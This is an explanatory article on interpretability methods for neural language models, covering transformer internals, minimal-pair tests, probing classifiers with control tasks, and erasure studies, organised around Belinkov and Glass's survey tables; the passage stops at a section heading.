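# Taxonomies of methods for interpreting what neural language models learn

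## Language models, their internal states, and what "learned" can mean

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a sentence, it computes how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next. A chatbot writes by picking one of these words, adding it to the text and running the calculation again. Today's language models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by training on large amounts of text. The models produce mostly grammatical sentences although nobody programs rules of grammar into them, and many studies try to establish what they have picked up about language and where in the network it is represented. Surveys sort these studies into tables by method, linguistic phenomenon and part of the network. To read such a table, one needs to know roughly how a network computes and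 what a researcher might mean by saying that a model "has learned" some piece of grammar.

### Why researchers began to look inside

*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) describes earlier "feature-rich" systems, for which engineers chose the inputs by hand, such as word endings, word classes, syntactic categories and semantic relations. At least in theory, a researcher could look up how much importance such a system gave to each feature, though Belinkov and Glass doubt that this was always feasible, since some of the statistical models had too many dimensions to interpret. An end-to-end network has only vectors between text and output, so it offers no list of named features to inspect. Much of the analysis work therefore searched the vectors for the categories that engineers used to supply, which helps explain why the phenomena in the survey tables resemble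 the chapters of a grammar book.

The practice goes back at least to 1986, when David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to form the past tense of English verbs and tracked its performance during training, to model how children acquire those forms. They also built a version with eight input and eight output units, small enough to describe exhaustively. In papers from 1990 and 1991, Jeffrey Elman trained networks to predict what comes next in artificial sentences and found that their internal states grouped words into lexical categories and captured number agreement. He also reduced those states to their few main directions of variation and plotted how they changed as the network processed a sentence word by word, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

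### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) follows the unfinished sentence "The man I saw yesterday" through Pythia-70m, a small open model built for research.

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, here five whole words, and looks each one up in a vocabulary of 50,304 entries. "The" is number 510 and "man" is 637. The tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces without regard to word structure. For example, "uphold" is a single token, but "upholds" becomes "up" and "holds". For common verbs, the singular and plural forms are two unrelated entries ("go" is 564, "goes" is 4566), so the model cannot rely on an -s at the end of the word and has to learn the pairing from use.

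Each token number then selects a row of a large table, the embedding matrix. The row is a vector of 512 numbers, the word embedding, and it is the same wherever the word occurs. From this point every token has its own running vector, which researchers call its residual stream. Pythia-70m has six layers, and each contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. Both blocks compute a vector and add it to the stream. For token $j$ at layer $l$,

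$$r_j^{l} = r_j^{l-1} + O_j^{l} + m_j^{l},$$

where $O$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the feed-forward block. A block can cancel what an earlier one wrote only by adding its opposite. In Pythia the two blocks work in parallel from the same input; in many other models, Google's Gemma among them, the feed-forward block comes second and takes in what attention has just added.

Attention is the only step at which information passes from one token to another. An attention block consists of several heads, each with its own weights. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, break the operation down as follows. The head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update "yesterday", it compares the query of "yesterday" with the keys of all the tokens up to and including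 "yesterday" itself, and turns the resulting scores into weights:

$$a_{i} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_i K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

Here $q_i$ is the query, $K$ holds the keys, $d_h$ is the number of entries in a query, and softmax converts a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then sums the values using these weights, and another matrix maps the sum back into the stream. If the weight on "man" is high, information from "man" arrives at "yesterday". Some such transfer has to happen because the choice between "is" and "are" as the next word depends on a noun three tokens back.

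The feed-forward block works on each token separately. One matrix expands the vector, a non-linear function acts on every entry of the result, and a second matrix shrinks it again. Most authors use "neurons" to mean the entries just after the non-linear function. Ferrando and colleagues describe a neuron as a pattern detector that adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how well the input matches its pattern.

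After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector of the final token by an unembedding matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry. Softmax then turns the scores into next-word probabilities. A model that handles the sentence correctly gives "is" a higher probability than "are".

Older studies also examine two other designs. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer too, but its attention runs in both directions and its task is to fill in a masked word in a sentence. Recurrent networks, the subject of most early work, have no attention heads of this kind. A simple recurrent network keeps a single state vector and updates it word by word, $h_t = R(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, so when it reaches "yesterday" it can use only the information about "man" that the state has preserved. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates that control what the state keeps and drops. An early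 survey therefore lists hidden states and gates as the parts under study, while a later one lists attention heads and neurons.

### Notation

Notation varies, but a common set of symbols comes from *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). The model is a function $f$ that maps an input $x$ to an output, $f_l(x)$ is its representation of the input at layer $l$, and $z$ is the linguistic property being studied. If $f$ is Pythia-70m and $x$ is the sentence above, $f_3(x)$ is five vectors of 512 numbers, one per token. Researchers usually pick one of these, such as the vector at "man". If $z$ is grammatical number, its value there is "singular". An activation is any number or vector that the network computes on the way to its output, and a component is a part that a researcher singles out, such as a layer, a head or a neuron. Belinkov uses $f_l(x)$ for any intermediate output, including attention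 weights, so two studies of "the representation" may be looking at different things.

### Minimal pairs

One way to find out whether a model handles agreement is to leave its inside alone and test its output. The usual instrument is the minimal pair: two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and the other not. An example from Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, is "The cats annoy Tim" against "The cats annoys Tim". The model passes if

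$$P(s_{\text{acceptable}}) > P(s_{\text{unacceptable}}),$$

and its score is the percentage of pairs it passes. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Up to the verb the two products are identical, so the verb and what follows it decide the outcome. Some studies compare only the two verb forms. BLiMP itself contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, generated from templates, and human judges who chose between the sentences agreed with its labels 96.4% of the time.

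Harder versions put a distractor between subject and verb, as in "The farmer near the clerks knows many people". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "know". *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) counts an item as passed only if the model also gets the mirror case right, where "farmers" is plural and "clerk" is singular. Without that condition, a model that always favoured singular verbs would score 50%.

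Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that a sentence's probability depends both on how likely anyone is to express that message and on whether the wording follows the grammar. For example, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". The first is ungrammatical, but people write about one moon far more often than about several. Some linguists think a model with real grammatical knowledge should allow us to set a probability below which a sentence counts as ungrammatical, but the influence of the message seems a good reason to compare pairs of sentences instead. A pair cancels that influence only if both sentences plausibly express the same message. The moon pair changes the noun, and changing the verb is safer. Every score therefore depends on how carefully someone built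 the pairs.

The results of agreement tests also depend on the choice of verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that after "The dogs that the cat sees", Pythia-70m gives the wrong form "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the right form "shoot" 0.00005. The model gets such choices right for verbs that are likely in the context, so a test that uses unlikely verbs would understate how well it ordinarily handles agreement. Larger models still have trouble with agreement in complex structures that people also find hard, and *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that this may reflect narrower patterns rather than a general rule.

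### Encoded, extractable, used

A good score on minimal pairs shows how a model behaves, but not how the network produces that behaviour. When researchers study the network's internal states, "the model has learned $z$" can mean three different things. Authors do not always say which one they mean, and Belinkov complains that words like "quality", "readability" and "usability" often appear without a definition. Subject–verb number agreement is a good example of the difference because *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) works through it in BERT.

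The weakest claim is that number is **encoded** in $f_l(x)$, meaning that someone who knew the vector would be less uncertain about whether the subject is singular or plural. Formally, the mutual information between $z$ and $f_l(x)$ is greater than zero. Earlier work that Lasri and colleagues cite showed that, under a mild assumption, a transformer's representations contain as much information as the sentence itself. Under that assumption, every layer encodes anything one could work out from the sentence, so being encoded does not distinguish one layer from another.

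Number is **extractable** if a simple procedure can read it out. The standard procedure is a probing classifier, a small model trained to predict $z$ from $f_l(x)$ while $f$ stays fixed. Lasri and colleagues used a linear one, which takes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in a BERT vector and converts it into a probability of "singular". They measured how much of the uncertainty about number this classifier could remove. For nouns and visible verbs, it removed nearly all of it at every layer. At the masked position, where BERT has to supply a verb, the starting vector is the same for every verb, so nothing was extractable at first. The extractable amount then rose through the layers as information about number arrived from elsewhere in the sentence, and about halfway up almost no uncertainty remained.

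That is still not evidence that BERT relies on it. Number is **used** if the model's output depends on it, and to show this one has to interfere. Lasri and colleagues took the direction $\theta$ that their classifier had found and removed it from each vector $r$ by projection,

$$r' = \left(I - \frac{\theta\theta^{\top}}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\right) r,$$

then trained a new classifier on what was left, removed its direction as well, and went on until no linear classifier could recover number. BERT's accuracy on sentences like "The boy that holds the keys [goes/go] to the movies" fell, and it fell most where the removal had destroyed most information. One might suspect that cutting pieces out of a vector damages the model in any case. But when they removed from the nouns the directions found on verbs, accuracy hardly changed. So the damage was specific, and BERT stores number in different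 directions for nouns and for verbs.

Lasri and colleagues say extractability is necessary but not sufficient for use, because no computation can extract more information from a vector than it contains. That argument shows only that the vector must encode the information. A model could read grammatical number in a non-linear way that a linear classifier misses, so the classifier's failure to find it is weaker evidence of absence than it looks.

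Evidence of use now exists for much larger models. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) examined six models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion), and found a single direction in the late layers of each that carries subject-verb agreement. It measured how often a model favours plural verbs more after a plural subject than after a singular one, which would be 0.5 by chance. The score was at least 0.91 when only that direction was kept and at most 0.25 when it was removed. Reversing the direction made the models favour the wrong verb form. After "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75. GPT-2 Medium, continuing the Declaration of Independence, wrote that "all men is created equal".

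Solinsky and Pakhomov's work on Pythia-70m shows that even an effect of this kind needs careful interpretation. They studied features, which are directions in the activations that a second network found without labels. Several features reliably mark plural nouns, but altering them makes no difference to the verb, so the information is encoded and extractable but unused. Another feature strongly promotes plural verbs when a researcher forces it to a high value at the end of phrases like "The dogs that the woman sees". Normally, however, it follows the number of "woman" rather than "dogs", the subject of the coming verb, and Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model does not use it for this kind of agreement. They therefore began to require that a feature both affect the output and normally take clearly different values after singular and plural subjects.

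## Classification by method, linguistic phenomenon and network component

In their 2019 journal survey, Belinkov and Glass classify each study of what a network has learned about language by the method used, the linguistic information sought and the part of the network examined. Supplementary table SM1 presents this classification in 42 rows, nearly all of which cover a single paper, with columns for component, property and method.

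In 28 of the 42 rows, the method column contains some form of classification, usually a probing classifier. Three of the 28 have "direct classification", which seems to mean that the researchers trained the network itself on the grammatical task. Clustering appears in six rows, comparison of likelihoods (the kind of test that minimal pairs allow) in three, and correlation in two. No row contains an intervention. The column has an obvious label for the classifiers in Lasri and colleagues' later work on number in BERT, but none for their removal of directions from the vectors.

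The properties studied include sentence length, word order, part of speech, tense, gender, case, syntactic roles and coreference. Work on speech models also covers phonemes, accents and speaker identity. The components include word embeddings, sentence embeddings, attention weights, and the states and gates of recurrent networks. Fifteen rows of the table mention recurrent networks, and only two mention transformers or self-attention.

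### Three studies and their rows

Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, tested whether a network trained only to translate also learns English syntax. They trained LSTM networks to translate English into French and German. In these systems, an encoder turns the English sentence into a vector, and a decoder writes the translation from that vector alone. To test for voice, they labelled 10,000 English sentences as active or passive, ran them through a French system's encoder and trained a logistic regression on 9,000 of the resulting vectors. It classified 92.8% of the other 1,000 correctly, compared with 82.8% for always answering "active".

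The same test on a network that had learned to copy English sentences gave 82.7%, so the probe did not detect voice. Yet the decoder of such a network reproduces its input almost word for word, scoring 89 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between texts. The copying network's vector must therefore encode voice in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

Shi and colleagues also probed for sentence-level properties (tense and the sequence of phrases at the top of the sentence's tree) and word-level properties (each word's part of speech and the smallest phrase around it). The word-level properties were easier to predict from the encoder's lower layer, while sentence-level properties, especially tense, were easier to predict from the upper layer.

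Belinkov and Glass list this study with "RNN states" as the component, the five labels as the properties and "classification" as the method. Even here, the choice of "RNN states" is a little arbitrary, because the network is a translation system and the table also has a label "NMT states", for neural machine translation. The table has no column for the comparison of layers, which is the finding they single out in their text.

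The row also leaves out a second experiment. Shi and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new decoder to write out the sentence's whole parse tree. They scored the trees by F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are right with the share of real phrases that the decoder found. On 569 sentences for which every system produced a usable tree, the trees from the French system's encoder scored 86.6, those from the copying network scored 70.9, and those from a network trained for parsing from the start scored 93.8. A decoder of this kind is highly non-linear and can work out much of the syntax itself, so Shi and colleagues relied more on the comparison between networks than on the absolute scores. They also used the trees to find what the French system's encoder was missing. Errors in which the main word of a phrase got the wrong part of speech did more than 16 times as much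 damage in its trees as in the parser's.

In the second study, *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016) trained separate LSTM language models, with only 64 units each, on many languages. They first used probes to predict part of speech, syntactic role, gender, case and other features from the activations of each gate, the hidden layer and the memory cell. The input and forget gates generally gave the best results and the memory cell the worst.

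Qian and colleagues then looked for syntactic depth. They numbered each word by its depth in a dependency tree, which links every word to the word it depends on, and compared these numbers with the average activation of a component's units at each word. The correlation was never strong. It reached 0.335 for the forget gate in Norwegian but was −0.022 for the input gate in English. They suggest this is because a language model has access only to the preceding words, whereas a word's depth depends on the whole sentence. Averaging may also have weakened the correlation, since the mean of 64 units could hide a single unit that followed depth closely.

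Belinkov and Glass mention the depth experiment in their text as an example of the correlation method. But the paper's row in SM1 lists "classification, correlation" under method and does not list depth under property, so a reader would naturally assume that activations were correlated with case or mood. The reader also cannot tell that the correlations were weak, because SM1 has no column for results. A property that researchers looked for and did not find is listed the same way as one they found.

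*Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech* (Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała, 2017) studies a network that matches spoken descriptions with pictures. The sound passes through a convolutional layer, which summarises short stretches of the signal, then five recurrent layers, and finally an attention layer that produces one vector for the whole utterance. Although the network was never taught phonemes, a probe could identify them, most easily from the first two recurrent layers. Those two layers also performed best in a test of which syllables lie closest together, and clustering grouped the phonemes roughly as linguists do.

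Alishahi and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell which word of a synonym pair an utterance contained, using 25 pairs. The classifiers did well with every recurrent layer but much less well with the final vector, which apparently keeps the meaning but loses much of the information about sound.

| Study | Component | Property | Method | In the paper but not in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
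| Shi and colleagues | RNN states | Part of speech, top syntactic sequence, smallest constituent, tense, voice | Classification | Parse trees from a new decoder; comparison of layers |
| Qian and colleagues | RNN states and gates | Part of speech, syntactic role, gender, case, definiteness, verb form, mood | Classification, correlation | Syntactic depth; sentence length; visualisation of single neurons |
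| Alishahi and colleagues | RNN states in audio-visual model | Phonemes, synonyms | Classification, clustering, discrimination | Correlation of distances; tests on the convolutional layer and the final vector |

Two properties and three methods allow six combinations in the last row, but the paper contains only four, because Alishahi and colleagues tested synonyms only with a classifier. When a study fills several cells, readers therefore have to check the paper to see which method was used for which property. Such studies are still worth seeking out, because "any single experiment may be misleading", as Alishahi and colleagues warn, since the result depends on choices such as the type of classifier or the clustering algorithm. Their case for phonemes in the lower layers is stronger because a probe and a comparison of distances, which can fail in different ways, ranked the layers in much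 the same order.

### Challenge sets and adversarial examples

Belinkov and Glass use other criteria for studies that test a model from outside. A challenge set is a collection of test sentences built to check particular phenomena, whereas an ordinary test corpus contains each phenomenon only as often as it happens to occur. They sort challenge sets by task, linguistic phenomenon, language, size, method of construction and method of evaluation. Their table of these sets, SM2, has 18 rows and omits the method of evaluation. BLiMP is too recent to be in the table, but it would be listed as an automatically constructed English set for language modelling, with 67,000 pairs.

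Handmade sets tend to be smaller than automatically built ones. For *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) wrote each sentence by hand to test one structural difference between English and French, and SM2 gives the size of their set as 108. Linzen and colleagues automatically extracted about 1.35 million sentences from running text to test subject–verb agreement. They argued that rare constructions would otherwise be too few to measure. According to Belinkov and Glass, automatic sets tend to cover less fine-grained properties, and handmade sets more varied phenomena. Two thirds of the 18 rows are about translation or inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), and all of them involve English.

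SM1 also lists Linzen and colleagues, as well as Gulordava and colleagues, who tested agreement in four languages. Both rows give "RNN states" as the component. But the only method listed for Gulordava and colleagues is the comparison of likelihoods, which uses only the model's output probabilities. The component column in that row identifies the kind of network tested, and isn't evidence that anyone located number agreement in its states.

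Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. For an input $x$ with the label $l$, the attacker looks for the closest $x'$ that gets a different one:

$$\min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x) = l,\; f(x') = l' \neq l.$$

An attacker can change every pixel of an image imperceptibly, but no change to a sentence is that small, and it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences. Some attackers therefore shift the word embeddings and then look for the nearest real word. Others introduce typos or add a distracting sentence.

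Belinkov and Glass sort the attacks by four criteria. The first is the attacker's knowledge, which is whether the attack uses the model's weights (white-box) or not (black-box). The second is specificity, which is whether the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance. The other two are the linguistic unit changed, such as a character, word or sentence, and the task. Of the 22 rows in their table, SM3, 12 are black-box attacks, and only five include attacks with a wrong answer chosen in advance.

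SM3 is mostly about robustness, since none of these criteria is a linguistic property. The unit column records where the attacker changed the text, and a model may fail on misspelt words for reasons that have little to do with its grammar. SM1 and SM2 do overlap, since both have a column for linguistic phenomena, and a reader interested in grammatical agreement has to look in both.

### Visualisation and input attribution

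The survey has no table for visualisation. The most common visualisation is a heatmap that colours each word by the activation of one neuron, and Belinkov and Glass include one for a neuron that tracks the position of words in the sentence. Another is a grid of attention weights between a sentence and its translation. In a well-known example, the high weights between "European Economic Area" and its French translation run in reverse order because French puts the adjectives after the noun. Belinkov and Glass also count clustering as visualisation, although it is one of the methods in SM1. They complain that researchers seldom test the quality of their visualisations. A few studies have asked people which of two visualisations seemed more accurate or which they trusted more.

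Under the same heading comes input attribution, which gives each word of the input a score for its contribution to the output. (The survey calls these scores saliency measures.) If a model continues "The man I saw yesterday" with "is", one would hope to find a high score on "man". A simple way to get the scores is from derivatives. If $S_c$ is the model's score for the answer $c$ and $e_i$ is the embedding of word $i$, the attribution is the size of

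$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e_i},$$

that is, how fast the score changes when the embedding moves a little.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, object that this method makes too strong an assumption by treating the score as a linear combination of the inputs. Their criticism applies partly to Jiwei Li's own earlier work. A derivative describes only the effect of a tiny change, but removing a word is a large change. If a model is already nearly certain of its answer, small changes to the decisive word may barely affect the output, so the word gets a low score. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky propose removing the word and running the model again.

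The survey puts computing derivatives under visualisation and removing words under "other methods", although both procedures aim to find out which words mattered. It puts a third approach, in which researchers vary the input and record which parts of the output change, in a separate section on explaining predictions.

### What went under "other methods"

Belinkov and Glass put work that did not fit elsewhere in a short section. One group of studies tests whether networks can learn formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In another, people try to spot an intruder in a list of words, which differs from the rest along one dimension of the word embeddings. If they find it easily, the dimension probably represents something they recognise. The third group measures the effect of erasing parts of a network or its input, a method most later authors call ablation.

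Li and colleagues give a full account of the procedure. They trained small networks to predict part of speech, named entities, prefixes, suffixes and similar features from pre-trained word embeddings of 50 dimensions. Then they set one dimension $d$ to zero, ran the network again without retraining it and computed the dimension's importance:

$$I(d) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \frac{S(e,c,\neg d) - S(e,c)}{S(e,c)}.$$

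Here $E$ is the set of examples, $S(e,c)$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label $c$, and $\neg d$ means that the dimension is erased. A value of 1 means that this loss doubles on average. (The paper prints the difference in the numerator the other way round, but then no score could exceed 1, and the reported scores go up to 104.)

In GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When Li and colleagues removed it and retrained the networks, dimension 26 took its place. Performance did not drop when they removed that dimension too and retrained again. Both dimensions varied with word frequency. Erasure measures what a particular trained network depends on, but a network retrained without that dimension may be able to use the same information from elsewhere.

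The method also works for whole words. In networks that classify the sentiment of film reviews, erasing "masterpiece" gave an importance score of 104 for a bidirectional LSTM and 3.3 for a simple recurrent network. Li and colleagues think the LSTM's gates help it focus on words that carry sentiment. That may be right, but the formula divides by the original loss, which is close to zero when a model is confident, so some of the gap could come from the LSTM's higher confidence. Negative scores are useful for finding errors. In "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", erasing "skip" reduced the loss by 83% because the network had associated the word with bad reviews.

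In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) searched for important neurons without labels, assuming that separately trained models learn similar properties. They showed that translation quality depended on these neurons, and that changing the activations of single neurons altered the translations in predictable ways.

SM1's design could accommodate such work. The study by Li and colleagues would need a row with erasure as the method, embedding dimensions and hidden units as the components, and properties such as parts of speech and affixes. Belinkov and Glass do not explain why the study has no row. Perhaps they regarded erasure as a way to explain decisions and reserved the table for studies that look for linguistic information.

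The omission is striking because they name the lack of causal evidence as a weakness of the field. They write that most of the work is about how far components correlate with linguistic properties, and that the field may lack a measure of how the encoding of a property affects the output. They credit Giulianelli and colleagues with some progress for improving a network's agreement by altering its hidden activations in the middle of a sentence, but note that the team did not report whether the change harmed the model in other ways.

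Belinkov and Glass also note that probing had become standard practice without a theory of what it measures, and without enough evidence on how the probe's task relates to the task the network was trained for. They add that little work explained predictions and that most of the analysis was about English. They found it difficult to draw overall conclusions from such varied studies, beyond the impression that networks learn frequent properties well and some rare ones less well. They expected the survey to be out of date on publication, and they invite readers to contribute missing methods on its website, *Analysis Methods in Neural NLP* (2019).

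The miscellaneous section has gained the most in importance since. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes interventions as a way to overcome the correlational limits of probing. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of work on large models, calls interventions, including ablation and patching, the gold standard for finding the component responsible for a behaviour. In patching, researchers replace an activation with one from another input. Researchers also still use probes. *For What Reason?* (2026), on how models encode cause and antithesis, combines them with patching and cites Shi and colleagues among the precedents for its probing. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classes probing and input attribution as evidence of association and ablation as evidence from intervention, which would make almost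 everything in SM1 evidence of association.

The standards for erasure have also become stricter. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops a formal theory of such experiments, counts the removal of a concept as successful only if it damages the behaviour that depends on the concept and leaves other behaviour unchanged. The GloVe experiment would probably not meet that condition, since erasing dimension 31 affected almost every task.

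## Probing classifiers

Two thirds of the rows in Belinkov and Glass's main table list some form of classification, so the table's value depends largely on what a probe's accuracy means. Probes are easy to train, but their accuracy is hard to interpret because a good score can come from the model's representations, from what the probe itself has learned, or from a property that is easy to predict anyway.

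### From annotated text to a score

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo for part of speech. ELMo is a language model from 2018 that consists of word embeddings and two LSTM layers, which process the sentence in both directions. The experiment followed the usual steps:

1. Freeze the model. Hewitt and Liang never changed ELMo's weights, because further training would alter the network they wanted to examine.
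2. Run it on annotated text. They used 39,832 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text in which annotators gave each word one of 45 tags, such as "plural noun".
3. Record the representations. For every word they kept the vector $h = f_l(x)$ from one layer, which has 1,024 numbers, together with the tag $z$.
4. Train the probe $g$ to predict $z$ from $h$.
5. Test it on sentences that played no part in fitting its weights.

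The simplest probe is linear:

$$g(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b).$$

The matrix $A$ has one weight for each combination of tag and activation, about 46,000 in all, and $b$ has one constant per tag. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the correct tags get high probabilities. This probe tagged 97.2% of the words correctly. A common alternative is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one or more hidden layers between $h$ and the tags. With one hidden layer of 1,000 units, it has about a million weights.

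Belinkov writes the score as $\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, D_O, D_P)$ because it depends on the probe $g$, the model $f$, the data $D_O$ used to train the model and the data $D_P$ used to train and test the probe. Researchers rarely control all four. Two published models usually differ in their training data as well as their design, so a gap between their probe scores doesn't show which design is better at learning syntax. Researchers also have to define the property $z$ in advance and annotate it, which has limited most probing to English and to familiar categories. Belinkov mentions one attempt to avoid this limit, in which the probe formed its own clusters. Some clusters matched known categories, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, while others had no counterpart in the usual annotations.

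### The structural probe

A part-of-speech probe predicts one label per word. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) looked for the whole dependency tree. In "The farmer near the clerks knows many people", "clerks" and "knows" are neighbours, but in the tree "knows" is one link away from "farmer" and three from "clerks". A network that represented these distances could use them to make the verb agree with "farmer".

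The probe is a matrix $B$ that transforms the vectors of all the words in a sentence. The squared distance between words $i$ and $j$ is then

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i - h_j)\big),$$

and training chooses $B$ to bring these distances as close as possible to the number of links $d_T$ in the annotated trees:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|.$$

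Dividing by the squared sentence length $|s|^2$ stops long sentences, which have more pairs of words, from dominating the result.

To get a tree for a new sentence, Hewitt and Manning computed the distances between all pairs of words and took the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects every word with the smallest total distance. They scored this tree with the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of the true links that appear in it, ignoring each link's direction and grammatical label.

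The best layer of BERT-large scored 82.5 and ELMo's first layer 77.0. Linking each word to the next scored 48.9, and an untrained LSTM layer on top of ELMo's word embeddings scored 59.8. A companion probe used the squared length of $Bh$ to predict each word's depth in the tree. On the same layer of BERT, it identified the root of the sentence 89.4% of the time. The trees could be recovered from few dimensions, as the score stopped rising when $B$ kept more than about 64 to 128.

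Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a deep network would almost certainly parse better from the same vectors. They chose a restrictive probe because its success supports the claim that a single linear transformation turns distances between vectors into distances in the parse tree. A successful parser would show only that the vectors contain enough information for parsing.

### Is 87.8% high?

Belinkov asks whether a probe's score of, for example, 87.8% is high. The easiest comparison is with the score from always giving the most common answer, as Shi and colleagues did for grammatical voice. A stricter one is to train the same probe on static word embeddings, which are the same in every sentence, to see how well the words alone predict the answer. A third is to train it on representations from a network with random weights.

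Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, report ELMo figures that allow the last two comparisons. Their untrained network keeps ELMo's trained word embeddings but has random weights in the layers above.

| Property | Word embeddings | Untrained first layer | Trained first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |
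| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 |

A score of 87.8% would be excellent for identifying the type of phrase, but for part of speech it would be worse than the score from word embeddings alone. The untrained layer does surprisingly well because even random weights mix information from neighbouring words into each vector, and the probe can learn to use it. For grammatical relations, this mixing accounts for 9.4 of the 13.1 points that the trained layer gains over the embeddings.

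Some researchers also estimate an upper bound by measuring how well people do the task, looking up the best published result, or training a dedicated system to predict $z$ directly from the text. The dedicated parser in Shi and colleagues' study provided such an estimate.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Unlike these baselines, Hewitt and Liang's control tasks keep the representations and change the labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn so that the tags were about as frequent as in the real data. If "the" happens to get the adverb tag, it keeps that tag in every sentence. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. For dependency links, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

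Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang obtained these results with the first LSTM layer of ELMo:

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
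| Dependency links, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links, MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

A linear probe predicts part of speech from ELMo's vectors with 97.2% accuracy, and a large MLP probe scores 0.1 points higher. The linear probe's score is still more informative about ELMo, because the linear probe is much worse at memorising. The MLP can learn almost any arbitrary assignment of tags to words, so it could score well with any vectors that let it recognise the words. Its high score is therefore weak evidence that ELMo arranges its vectors by part of speech.

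Selectivity measures a probe's ability to memorise, so a low value doesn't prove that the probe memorised anything in the real task. But Hewitt and Liang found some indirect evidence of memorisation in the probes' errors. The large MLP often labelled singular names ending in -s, such as "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural, while the linear probe did so much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined two separate clues, that the word looked plural and that it was part of a name, into a category that the representation itself did not indicate.

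Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time, but it did not reliably make MLPs more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units worked better and barely reduced accuracy on part of speech. For dependency links, Hewitt and Liang accept that an MLP may be the better choice despite its low selectivity, because a bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a matrix, seems unable to extract some information about the tree.

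Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between representations. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first LSTM layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), and an untrained layer scored nearly as well (96.3%), which suggests that the second layer adds almost nothing. But the probe's selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0) or the untrained layer (20.6). Hewitt and Liang propose that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what ELMo has learned about their role in the sentence.

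Control tasks also have limits. Belinkov points out that they suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on the control task must come from the probe. It tested a method that gets the labels by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.5% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared. However, a different test in the same paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The likely explanation is that the representations help with the control task too, because they usually encode which word they stand for, and the word determines the random tag.

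### Information gain and the argument for powerful probes

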